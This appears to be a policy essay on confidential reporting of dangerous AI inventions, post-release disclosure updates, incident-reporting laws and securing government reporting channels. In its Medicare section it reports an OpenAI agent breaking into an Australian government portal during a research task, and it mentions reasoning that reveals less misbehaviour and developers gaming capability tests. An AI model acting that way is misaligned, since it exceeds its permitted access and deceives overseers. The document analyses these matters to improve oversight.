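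A government can get companies to report with a much smaller penalty if it makes reporting less costly and discovery more likely. If a report causes no automatic delay, its cost falls to $5 million and a penalty above $50 million is enough. If protection for employees who speak up also raises the chance of discovery to 25%, the penalty needed falls to $20 million. The dollar amounts are invented, but a large fine is clearly a poor remedy for a reporting system that companies distrust.

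American law already protects the reporting company to some extent. Federal officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority, and agencies can withhold trade secrets when someone requests government records. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation for taking its property if it promises to keep the company's data confidential and then discloses it. A reporting law should explicitly promise confidentiality.

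Employees have less protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets them disclose a trade secret to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer worried about a dangerous but legal method may not qualify. Requiring companies to report such methods would help, because a company's failure to report would itself be a violation.

The law should also limit how officials can use a report against the company that made it. American pilots, for example, can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they report an unintentional safety violation to NASA within ten days. AI developers could receive similar protection for honest reports, but the protection should not cover false statements or deliberate harm.

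Governments can offer priority rights as a reward at little expense, but the rights need a time limit. If a report secured a patent filing date indefinitely, a company could keep its method secret for years, wait for others to invent it and then claim a patent against them. A provisional patent application already secures a date for one year, so a sufficiently detailed report could count as one for the same period. A shorter report could serve as dated proof that the company was using the method before a rival applied for a patent, which might let the company keep using it. In either case, the confidential report should not count as publication or sale, so that the company can still seek a patent later.

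Compensation makes most sense when officials ask a company to hold back a product or a paper. Paying for every report would attract trivial ones. The awards under the Atomic Energy Act are too uncertain to influence a large company. A fixed daily payment during a hold would be easier to administer than a lawsuit over what the invention might have earned, and it would discourage officials from extending the hold without good reason.

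Companies that hide an invention could be fined in proportion to revenue, and a senior executive could be required to sign each report. This would be safer than copying Bayh-Dole and taking away their rights in the invention. If courts refused to protect unreported trade secrets, for instance, that would mostly help thieves, who are one of the main reasons to worry about these inventions.

### A model report form

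A confidential report has to help an official decide how worried to be and whom to warn, so it needs less technical detail than a patent specification and more information about the circumstances. The form below shows how the company might report its training method.

| Field | Example entry | In a patent specification |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Company name, secure telephone number, signature of the head of research | Names the inventors, but no emergency contact |
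| Triggering event | Experiment on 12 January 2027 cut training cost by more than two-thirds | Not required; the filing date matters instead |
| Stage | Works on small models; a large training run starts in March | Not required; the inventor need not have built anything |
| Capability gained | Same test scores at 8% to 15% of the usual cost | Advantages are optional; claims define what the owner controls |
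| Evidence | Six experiments, including one failure; nobody outside has repeated them | Enough to support the claims; failures usually left out |
| How it works | One paragraph naming the general approach | Enough detail for a skilled reader to repeat it |
| Possible harm | Smaller groups could afford to train models that help with cyberattacks | Not required, and applicants rarely volunteer it |
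| What a harmful user still needs | About $5 million of computing, training data, five experienced engineers | Nothing essential beyond ordinary skill and materials |
| Who knows | 14 employees and one contractor; code on an isolated server | Not required |
| Chance of rediscovery | Two published papers come close; perhaps a year | Earlier work matters only for showing that the invention is new |
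| Plans | No paper or patent; product release in June | Not required |
| Help requested | Advice on securing the code before the March run | No equivalent |
| Permitted recipients | Reporting office and its technical advisers; ask before sharing further | Everyone, normally after 18 months |
| Material left out | Code, exact settings and weights; officials can inspect them on site | The inventor cannot leave out anything needed for enablement |

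The company should be able to answer "unknown", particularly for harm and rediscovery. If the form requires confident predictions within two weeks, most of the answers will be guesses by lawyers. For the drug-discovery model, the company would say in the evidence field that the model proposes toxic molecules, but would not list any. For the flaw-finding tool, the request for help would be the most urgent field, because the maintainers of the affected software need to hear about serious flaws immediately.

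Anyone who stole the completed form would still have to work out the method, but they would know that a saving of roughly 90% was possible. A competent rival may need only that to know where to look. The government should therefore let the company report the saving as a broad range and give officials the exact figure in person.

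## Updating the disclosure after release

This form, like a patent application, can include only what the company knows when it files. After a year of sales, the company will have refined the product, learned to make it more cheaply, and heard from customers about uses and failures that nobody predicted. Some of those discoveries may matter more for security than anything in the original description.

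### What an early description leaves out

In *Learning by using* (1983), the economist Nathan Rosenberg described how people who use a product learn things that its makers could not have learned by building it. He thought earlier accounts of innovation had missed this kind of learning. Some of the knowledge leads to better designs. The rest changes only how people use or maintain the product they already have, as when an airline learns that it can safely wait longer between engine overhauls.

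*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) repeats Rosenberg's figure that a jet engine's maintenance costs may fall to 30% of their initial level after ten years of use. It also investigates why testing misses so many problems. After a computer manufacturer installed two new kinds of circuit-board machine in its factories, users ran into 27 problems serious enough to repair, 22 of which surprised both the designers and the users. One machine, for instance, could not find its position marks on yellow boards because the factory had sent the designers only green samples.

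In 15 of the 22 cases, the information needed to foresee the problem existed during design, and in ten of those the designers had it but did not see that it mattered. In the other seven cases, people created the information after the machine arrived, mostly by finding new ways to work with it. A longer form might have helped with the five problems that designers could have discovered by asking the factory, but no form could have covered the seven that arose from later use. Two machines from one manufacturer are a small sample. Still, the users of a general AI model vary far more than the workers in a few factories, so its developer should expect more surprises.

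Patent law makes the problem worse by rewarding early filing. *The Folly of Early Filing in Patent Law* (Cotropia, 2009) argues that inventors file before they have enough technical and market information, which leads to too many patents, vague patent boundaries and inventions nobody develops. Cotropia would require inventors to have a working version before examination, though not a commercial product.

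This would improve the information that examiners receive. Security reviewers would also still see the invention early if the inventor could file first and build the working version later. But Cotropia's test is whether the invention works for its intended purpose, and dual-use inventions cause concern because of their other uses.

### Adding information to a patent later

An applicant who adds new technical matter to a pending application will almost certainly lose the original filing date for that matter, so applicants almost never do. Fromer (2016), in *Dynamic Patent Disclosure*, calls the resulting disclosure "early and static" and proposes a duty that continues after filing. A patent owner would have to tell the patent office whenever the owner or a licensee released a product covered by the patent, or a new version of one, and the office would publish the link between the product and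 the patent. Readers could then buy the product and take it apart to understand the patent.

Fromer considers requiring patent owners to disclose everything useful they learn after filing, but does not recommend it because of the cost and the difficulty of checking compliance. Her narrower proposal is modeled on the Orange Book, in which the US drug regulator lists the patents on each approved medicine.

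Even a list of products could be expensive to maintain. A smartphone may involve a very large number of patents, and an owner with many licensees would have to track what they all sell. Fromer replies that the owner can still do this more cheaply than a stranger can, and that competitors can't reasonably be expected to understand a patent's limits if its own owner cannot. If the costs were still too high, the law could reward disclosure instead of requiring it, for example with better damages in infringement suits.

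Owners may also object that the list would help rivals. Makers of biological medicines fought to keep their patents out of the regulator's equivalent list to protect trade secrets. Fromer suggests that a wish for secrecy or for surprise lawsuits may not deserve much weight. That is reasonable when the rival is another drug company, but not when the reader might be a poisoner, because the list would show exactly which product to buy and take apart. Updates on sensitive inventions should therefore go into a restricted annex or a confidential report.

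Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. Some owners would list patents that do not cover their products, to scare off competitors, and others would leave patents out. Fromer would copy the penalties for falsely marking a product as patented. When she wrote, these were a fine of up to $500 or damages to an injured competitor, and neither would deter a large AI developer. A competitor is also unlikely to sue over a missing safety update, because it cannot know that one was due.

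An AI company's list of products would show officials that the company had started using its training method commercially, but not what the resulting models could do. Fromer also doesn't say which new versions of a product would need a new entry. That question is minor for most products but central for a model that its developer changes every few weeks.

### How a finished model improves

A developer can improve a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on selected examples. Users can also give it tools such as a web browser, write better instructions (prompts), or let it work longer on each problem. Under Rosenberg's distinction, fine-tuning changes the model, while a better prompt improves the results from the same model.

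Tom Davidson and three colleagues reviewed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase and some to more than a twentyfold one, although fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates are rough and based on published results from models that are now obsolete, but later experiments have also found large gains.

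*s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model on just 1,000 worked problems, which raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from 27% to 50%. Forcing the model to continue reasoning when it would have stopped raised the score to 57%. Later that year, Moonshot reported that its open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking correctly answered 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, without tools and 45% with them. Changing only the prompt can also help. The program GEPA, which rewrites a prompt based on the model's mistakes, raised a small OpenAI model's score on a mathematics competition from about 47% to 57%.

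The most relevant result for security comes from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). AISI had models attack simulated computer networks and varied how much text each could read and write during an attempt. Raising this limit tenfold improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the attack.

Multiplying these gains together would be misleading, because the techniques overlap and developers now build many of them into a model before release. The size of the next improvement is unpredictable, but a score from release day can clearly become outdated even if nobody trains a new model.

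### Duties to report again

Three sets of rules for large AI models continue to apply after release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
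- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them.

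| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, which under the code includes a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer knows of an incident or has good reason to believe in one; same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
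| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services; same exception | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may share reports within government | Much the same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
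| Later findings | Developer may amend its report | Developer may amend its report | Code requires updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |

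The American laws are weak on updates. A developer that learns six weeks after reporting an incident that it was much worse than it seemed "may file an amended report", but does not have to. Both states require a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, and large developers must explain how they decide what counts as substantial. These developers could decide that new tools or a higher limit on computation do not count.

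The closest thing to a regular update in either state is a confidential summary, normally due every three months, of the risks from a large developer's internal use of its models. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to the change. New York's confidentiality clause for these summaries is carelessly drafted, because it refers to a different section from the one that requires them.

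The European code suits this purpose better. Its signatories must update a model's safety report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation when the model runs. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties still bind developers that do not sign.

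All three regimes focus on large general-purpose models, so they would probably miss both the drug-discovery model and the cheaper training method.

### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia is a good test of these rules. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without a public model's usual safeguards. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

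OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month and said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised and that Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure.

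California's law was in force throughout, but it almost certainly did not require a report. The incident caused no known deaths or injuries, the known damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and the agent attacked a third party rather than deceiving OpenAI. New York's law would have given the same result. In September Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, had told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover" an earlier incident involving OpenAI agents and a German wiki. The European code might have covered the Medicare breach, if the breach counted as serious.

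If all three regimes had applied and their deadlines had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the European code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, and 27 August under California's rule. Meeting any of these deadlines would have brought the report at least two weeks earlier. However, 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had passed by the time OpenAI documented the incident, and a deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that part of the delay. Developers should also have a duty to check what their agents have been doing, though checking may be getting harder. Fortune reports that OpenAI's tests of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

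The reports would also have gone to regulators in California, New York and the EU. None of the three regimes clearly requires a developer to tell a foreign government that its model has broken into that government's computers. A better rule would require the developer to notify the owner of the affected system as well as the regulator, since only the owner can repair it.

In OpenAI's defence, it found the breach itself, told the agency and offered supporting evidence. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that, after the wiki incident, OpenAI had also admitted that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI promised a voluntary framework. Regulators should avoid penalising companies for searching their own records, because a company can avoid having anything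 to report by not looking. But voluntary disclosure let OpenAI decide when to report, and it took four weeks to send the email.

The breach also showed that the model, working as an agent on an ordinary research task, could find and use a previously unknown weakness in a government server. Officials would have wanted to know about this even if nobody had been harmed.

### A rule for when to update

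A government could require a new report whenever a model's success rate on a sensitive task has at least doubled since the last report. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding tool tests how often the tool can break into a realistic computer system without help, and gets these results.

| Stage | Success rate | Compared with last report | New report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 4% | No earlier report | Initial report |
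| Release | 7% | 1.75 times | No |
| Developer adds tools | 15% | 3.75 times | Yes |
| Users discover better methods | 33% | 2.2 times | Yes |

The rule produces two updates, both after release. It compares each result with the last report rather than the last test, so a slow rise still triggers an update. If the tool's success rate went from 4% to 7%, 13%, 24% and 44%, it would rise elevenfold without doubling between any two consecutive tests. The company would report at 13% and again at 44%.

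The lack of a report at release is a weakness. The rate rose only from 4% to 7%, but the number of people who could use the tool may have risen from 20 to 20 million. Releasing the tool or publishing its weights should require an update, whatever the score. For covered frontier models, officials may already have a report from early testing, but that arrangement is voluntary.

Doubling also stops working at high success rates. A company that has reported a rate of 55% would never have to report again, because the rate cannot reach 110%, even if its tool became far more dependable and succeeded 99% of the time. Requiring an update when the odds of success double solves this. For a success rate p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a rate of 55% gives odds of about 1.2. The odds double at a rate of 71% and double again at 83%. In the table, the odds rule requires the same two updates as the original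 rule.

### Thresholds and testers

When success rates are low, chance alone can trigger a report. A tool with a 4% success rate averages four successes in 100 test tasks. Even if the tool has not changed, about one repeat test in 20 will show eight or more successes and produce a false update. With 1,000 tasks, this would almost never happen.

Even a low success rate can matter, because an intruder can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, 50 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. This matters more for break-ins, where the intruder immediately knows whether an attempt has worked, than for a proposed poison, which someone would have to make and test. The minimum rate for reporting should therefore be lower when attackers can check results easily.

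A test score is also weak evidence of how much the tool helps. Officials would learn more by comparing people who have the tool with similar people who have only a search engine. Such trials are slow and expensive, so it would make sense to monitor success rates routinely and run a trial when they become concerning. For the training method, the company could track the cost of reaching a given ability and report again whenever that cost halves.

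The developer is best placed to run routine tests because it has the model and the usage records. But it also has reasons to avoid results that would require an update, and it could do so by using old tools or stopping each attempt early. The rule should therefore require two results every three months. The first would use the same tasks, tools and computing budget as the last report, to show whether the model itself had changed. The second would use the best publicly known methods at the time, to show what users could do with the model. An outside evaluator could repeat a sample of both tests with unpublished tasks, so that the developer could not train the model to do well or badly on them.

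Neither result will include a method that users keep to themselves. Companies already pay outsiders who report software flaws, and a developer could offer similar rewards for reporting new ways to increase a model's dangerous abilities. Rewards would work well for security researchers but poorly for criminals, who can earn more by keeping a method secret.

### Beyond the reach of an update

If the company runs the flaw-finding tool on its own computers, it can respond to an updated disclosure by removing a feature, limiting how long the tool works on one target or blocking a customer. None of these measures works once people have downloaded the weights, although the update may still help those who maintain vulnerable systems.

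The company will also stop seeing what users do. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no usage records and probably does not have to report the work under American law. California and New York both define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself used in training, and fine-tuning takes very little. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation.

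A developer can try to measure some of these changes in advance. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk level. This result is a much better basis for a release decision than the score of the unmodified model. But the test could use only the techniques that OpenAI knew in 2025, and people can apply newer ones to the same weights for as long as they keep a copy.

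For open weights, officials need the forecast before release. The flaw-finding tool scored 7% on release day, but the decision to publish its weights should depend on the 33% that users eventually reached. Nobody would know that figure in advance, so the company would have to test the tool with the best available fine-tuning and add-on tools, then add a margin for methods not yet invented.

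## Protecting and auditing the reporting channel

A company that follows these rules will give officials an accurate forecast of how much damage its tool could do. If other developers do the same, one government office will soon hold descriptions of many of the country's most sensitive AI inventions, including some that their owners never published. A spy could then steal those descriptions by breaking into that office instead of twenty separate companies.

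The recipient of a report may itself divert the invention. Intelligence agencies and some police forces want new ways to break into computers. A report that a company sends to protect the public could help them do so, even if no one steals it.

### Theft, leaks, state use and favouritism

Even the best-protected agencies can lose such material. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that apparently came from the NSA. One of them exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had reportedly kept to itself for more than five years. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it. In May criminals or spies, probably North Korean, used the flaw to spread the WannaCry program to hundreds of thousands of computers, including some in British hospitals. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

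A stolen report of an AI invention could stay useful for longer than a stolen report of a software flaw. A software flaw can't be exploited on computers that have installed the patch, but no patch can stop a thief from using a cheaper training method. Sharing reports with allies, as NATO members do with secret patent applications, increases the number of offices from which the reports could be stolen.

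Insiders can leak sensitive material without breaking into a system. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave the website WikiLeaks a large collection of the agency's hacking tools in 2016. An internal CIA review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency might never have noticed the loss if WikiLeaks had not published the material.

Favouritism is harder to prove because it doesn't require leaking a document. An official could tell a rival company that somebody has cut training costs by 90%. Officials can also favour companies openly. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, warn that a secret NSA benchmark, combined with a government role in choosing who gets early access to a model, lets officials pick winners and losers. They still think the security benefits justify the risk.

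The best-documented concern about use by the state itself comes from China.

### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, companies that supply hardware or software in China have had to report any security flaw they discover in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has had a reasonable chance to fix it, or give the details to foreign organisations other than the maker. Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* gives fines of up to 500,000 yuan for a supplier and 100,000 yuan for the person responsible. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists the rule among the country's main cybersecurity laws.

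Companies have reason to take reporting seriously. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used software library. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) notes that the legal basis for the suspension is unclear.

The ministry is an industry regulator, but the rule requires it to pass reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT, China's computer emergency centre. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) reports that CNCERT runs its own database. The partners with access to it include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and Topsec, a military contractor that investigators have connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. The police ministry also hacks targets inside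 China, so the reports could help with domestic surveillance as well as attacks abroad.

This is good evidence that the security services can get the reports, but there is less direct evidence that they use them for attacks. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use a larger number of previously unknown flaws in the rule's first year and called the rule a likely cause, though a year is a short time. CNCERT used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year, but in 2022 it published ten. That could mean that officials were withholding reports, or that CNCERT was waiting for manufacturers to release fixes. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its products to the ministry but hearing nothing back about those that others had found.

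Other evidence makes misuse of the compulsory reports more plausible, but it concerns different channels. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (Moriuchi and Ladd, 2017) predates the rule by four years and examines a database that the intelligence ministry ran itself. Leaked files from the hacking contractor i-Soon concern the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest that a researcher quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) called a "likely vulnerability feeder system". According to Lawfare, i-Soon's employees believed that security agencies passed the contest's discoveries to contractors.

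China's foreign ministry says the rule is meant to prevent leaks and that it supports reporting flaws directly to manufacturers, including foreign ones. The system may also help defenders, because security companies with access to the reports could learn to detect an attack before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm whether companies get that access, since only Chinese nationals can use the platform. There seems to be no public evidence linking a particular attack to a flaw that a company reported under the rule. Even without such proof, a company may hesitate to report a flaw if it knows that an intelligence agency has access.

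### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw

American companies have no general duty to tell the government about software flaws. The conflict of interest arises with flaws that agencies find or buy themselves, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process handles it. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds or buys a new flaw submits it, and other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, the Treasury, the CIA and the Pentagon, then decides whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for intelligence, military or police work. If the board keeps a flaw, it reconsiders that decision every year.

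The US process is better designed than China's because people who want the flaw repaired take part in the decision. But the NSA provides the secretariat, and agreements with sellers or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the process. The public also learns very little. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had gone through the process in earlier years, but did not say how many it kept secret.

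The process would be a poor model for confidential reports on AI inventions. If the board could keep secret the flaws that a company's tool had found, the company would be supplying the government's hackers by reporting them. A reporting law should require officials to disclose every such flaw to the people who can repair it.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Collecting less information is the most reliable protection, because nobody can steal from the office what it does not have. The model report form already leaves out code, exact settings and weights, and restricted annexes to patent applications should omit them too. The drawback is that officials have to visit the company to check its claims, which gives a company that wants to mislead them more control over what they see.

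How long the office keeps reports also affects how much a thief could copy. An office that receives 200 reports a year will eventually hold 1,000 if it keeps each for five years, and 100 if it keeps each for six months. But early deletion would repeat the War Office's mistake with Szilard, whose invention looked unimportant until the science changed.

When a report expires, the office could solve most of this problem by returning the text to the company and keeping only a short title, the date and a hash of the text. If the subject became important later, officials could ask for the text again and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a working system of this kind for software flaws, in which the company publishes a hash of each finding at the start and the details later, so that outsiders can check that they match. The risk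 for government is that the reporting company might lose the text or go out of business.

Separating the receiving office from agencies that could exploit the reports works only if the separation covers everyone who later receives a copy. A civilian receiving office is not enough, since China's reports also go to a civilian ministry first. Separation also deprives the office of expertise, because many of the people who best understand an attack work for intelligence agencies. Britain accepts the conflict of interest and makes its National Cyber Security Centre part of GCHQ. As a compromise, intelligence agencies could lend specialists to a civilian office, where they could read reports but not take copies back, although they would still remember what they read.

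Logging every access to a report is cheap and deters casual snooping. It works only if someone outside the office checks the logs, and it mostly detects leaks after they happen. The logs are also sensitive, because they show which inventions worry officials most.

Legal limits on use would bar officials from using a report for hacking, for government purchasing or to benefit a competitor. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is a partial precedent in American law. It restricts what the government can do with security information that companies submit voluntarily. One drawback of such limits is that the government might have to give up a chance to spy on a hostile state. They are also hard to enforce, because an agency can always claim that it made the discovery independently, and this will be true more often as rediscovery becomes more common. Agencies should therefore have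 to keep dated records of their own discoveries.

Outside reviewers could compare a sample of reports with the logs and with what officials did. Each reviewer adds a risk of leaks, so a small panel with security clearances would be safer than a large committee, though easier for the agencies to win over.

Officials who break the rules should face penalties. The fines Garrigues lists for China apply to companies and their staff, not to a ministry that misuses a report. In the United States, disclosing a trade secret without authority is a crime, but an official who passes one to a hacking unit in the same government might not be breaking that law. A new offence should cover misuse as well as disclosure. It should exempt officials who warn the wrong person in good faith, because otherwise officials will be too cautious to warn anyone quickly.

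### When openness works better

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, and computer security researchers have likewise argued for decades against relying on secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this argument to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but think that designers who depend on secrecy get a false sense of security and lose the help of outsiders who would have found their mistakes.

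The argument is strongest for defences. If a developer invents a filter that stops a model from helping with weapons, outside researchers should be able to study how it works and try to break it. A filter that fails once people understand it will probably fail anyway, because attackers can experiment with it.

The case for disclosure is much weaker for a toxin recipe. Kerckhoffs was writing about systems that their owners could redesign, but nobody can redesign the human body to resist a toxin. Showing the recipe to more people would not make the toxin safer, so the details should stay confidential for as long as they would substantially help someone who wants to cause harm. A summary might still go to doctors and to companies that sell the ingredients.

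For software flaws, researchers have settled on coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker before they publish. The right delay before publication depends on how soon someone else will find the flaw. In November Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's standard delay from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic says AI models are rediscovering flaws more often, so a flaw is unlikely to stay private for 90 days. Some makers will not fix their flaws by the new deadlines, and publication will then help attackers. The policy allows more time for flaws that are especially hard to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

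The flaw-finding tool itself fits neither approach perfectly. It seems best to give it to maintainers before general release and to publish enough about its tests for outsiders to judge its abilities. A short period of confidentiality makes sense for the cheaper training method while officials revise their thresholds.

### Secret thresholds and private phone calls

Reports can be kept confidential even when the rules for reporting are public. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected to the classified threshold in the June 2026 executive order because most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. Researchers could train a model without knowing that the order covers it. They would also find it hard to argue that officials had applied the threshold unfairly.

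Officials need to keep the test questions secret so that developers cannot train for them, but that does not justify hiding the pass mark or the kinds of ability that count. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, suggested that the NSA keep a private set of tests and let anyone submit a model. Developers could then learn how their models performed without seeing the questions.

Informal contact creates a similar problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May that without a settled process, government access to models continues through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case. They wrote after the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier version of the order about three hours before it was due to begin. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning to object. Trump signed a revised order a week later, which answers part of the criticism,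 but a framework that outsiders cannot read leaves plenty of room for private arrangements.

A company that discovers a dangerous ability on a Saturday night should be able to phone an official immediately. But a call leaves no access log and no record of what the official promised, so the official should have to file a written record within a day, and the company should get a copy.

### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

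Even a secure and fair channel can fail to protect anyone if the recipients lack the time to act. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives approved partners a powerful model for finding software flaws. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws and keeps a public ledger of those it reports to the maintainers.

In November a researcher at the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received, a repair rate of about 4% (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic (2026) counts 629 repairs among 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the figures differ because Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a repair, while VulnCheck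 counted only the ledger entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that repairs Glasswing partners make quietly to their own products do not appear in the ledger.

By 22 May, maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's site. By November the repaired share had doubled, but the number of unrepaired flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Many of these had been reported recently, so more repairs will presumably follow.

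The delays begin before a report goes out. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Some maintainers have therefore agreed to receive unchecked reports, which leaves the checking to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that curl, a common program for transferring data, had 34 published reports, of which the project rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and was still assessing nine.

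A government office could fall behind in the same way. Suppose it can assess 10 reports a week and receives 12. After a year it has 104 waiting. If officials take them in order, a new report will wait more than 10 weeks, which is too long for a model that the company plans to release in a month. The backlog also makes the office a better target for thieves. Frazier and Rozenshtein already question whether CAISI has the staff to test every model in time, since developers had recently released six in three months.

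The office could assess the most urgent reports first, but it would have to rely partly on the companies' own ratings of urgency. It should also raise its reporting threshold if the queue keeps growing. Openly accepting that some moderate risks will be missed would be better than taking every report and reading the serious ones too late.

### Measuring success

Six indicators would show reasonably well whether the whole system, including patent secrecy, was working. One of them concerns wrongful holds, which are holds that were not justified by the evidence officials had at the time, even if the invention later turned out to be dangerous.

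| Indicator | Can officials measure it? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sensitive inventions reported | Only by estimate | Nobody knows the total, and trivial reports can make the share look higher |
| Time to decision | Yes, easily | Officials can save time by barely reading the reports, and an average hides the slowest cases |
| Wrongful holds | Partly, if outsiders review a sample | A low number may mean that reviewers are too lenient or see too little evidence |
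| Holds overtaken by rediscovery | Partly, by searching papers, patents and products | Attackers keep their discoveries secret, and even a hold cut short may have given defenders useful time |
| Leaks | Only the ones that someone detects | Better monitoring raises the count, while a skilled theft leaves it at zero |
| Shifts from patents to trade secrecy | Roughly, by comparing filings in reviewed fields with similar fields | Figures arrive at least 18 months late, and companies have other reasons to prefer secrecy |

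Audits and employees' disclosures can help estimate the share of sensitive inventions that companies report. Suppose they reveal 20 sensitive inventions, eight of which companies had already reported. If those 20 are typical, companies report about 40% of their sensitive inventions, and an office with 60 genuine reports could estimate that there are about 150 in total. The estimated share will be too high if auditors mainly find conspicuous inventions, which companies are also more likely to report.

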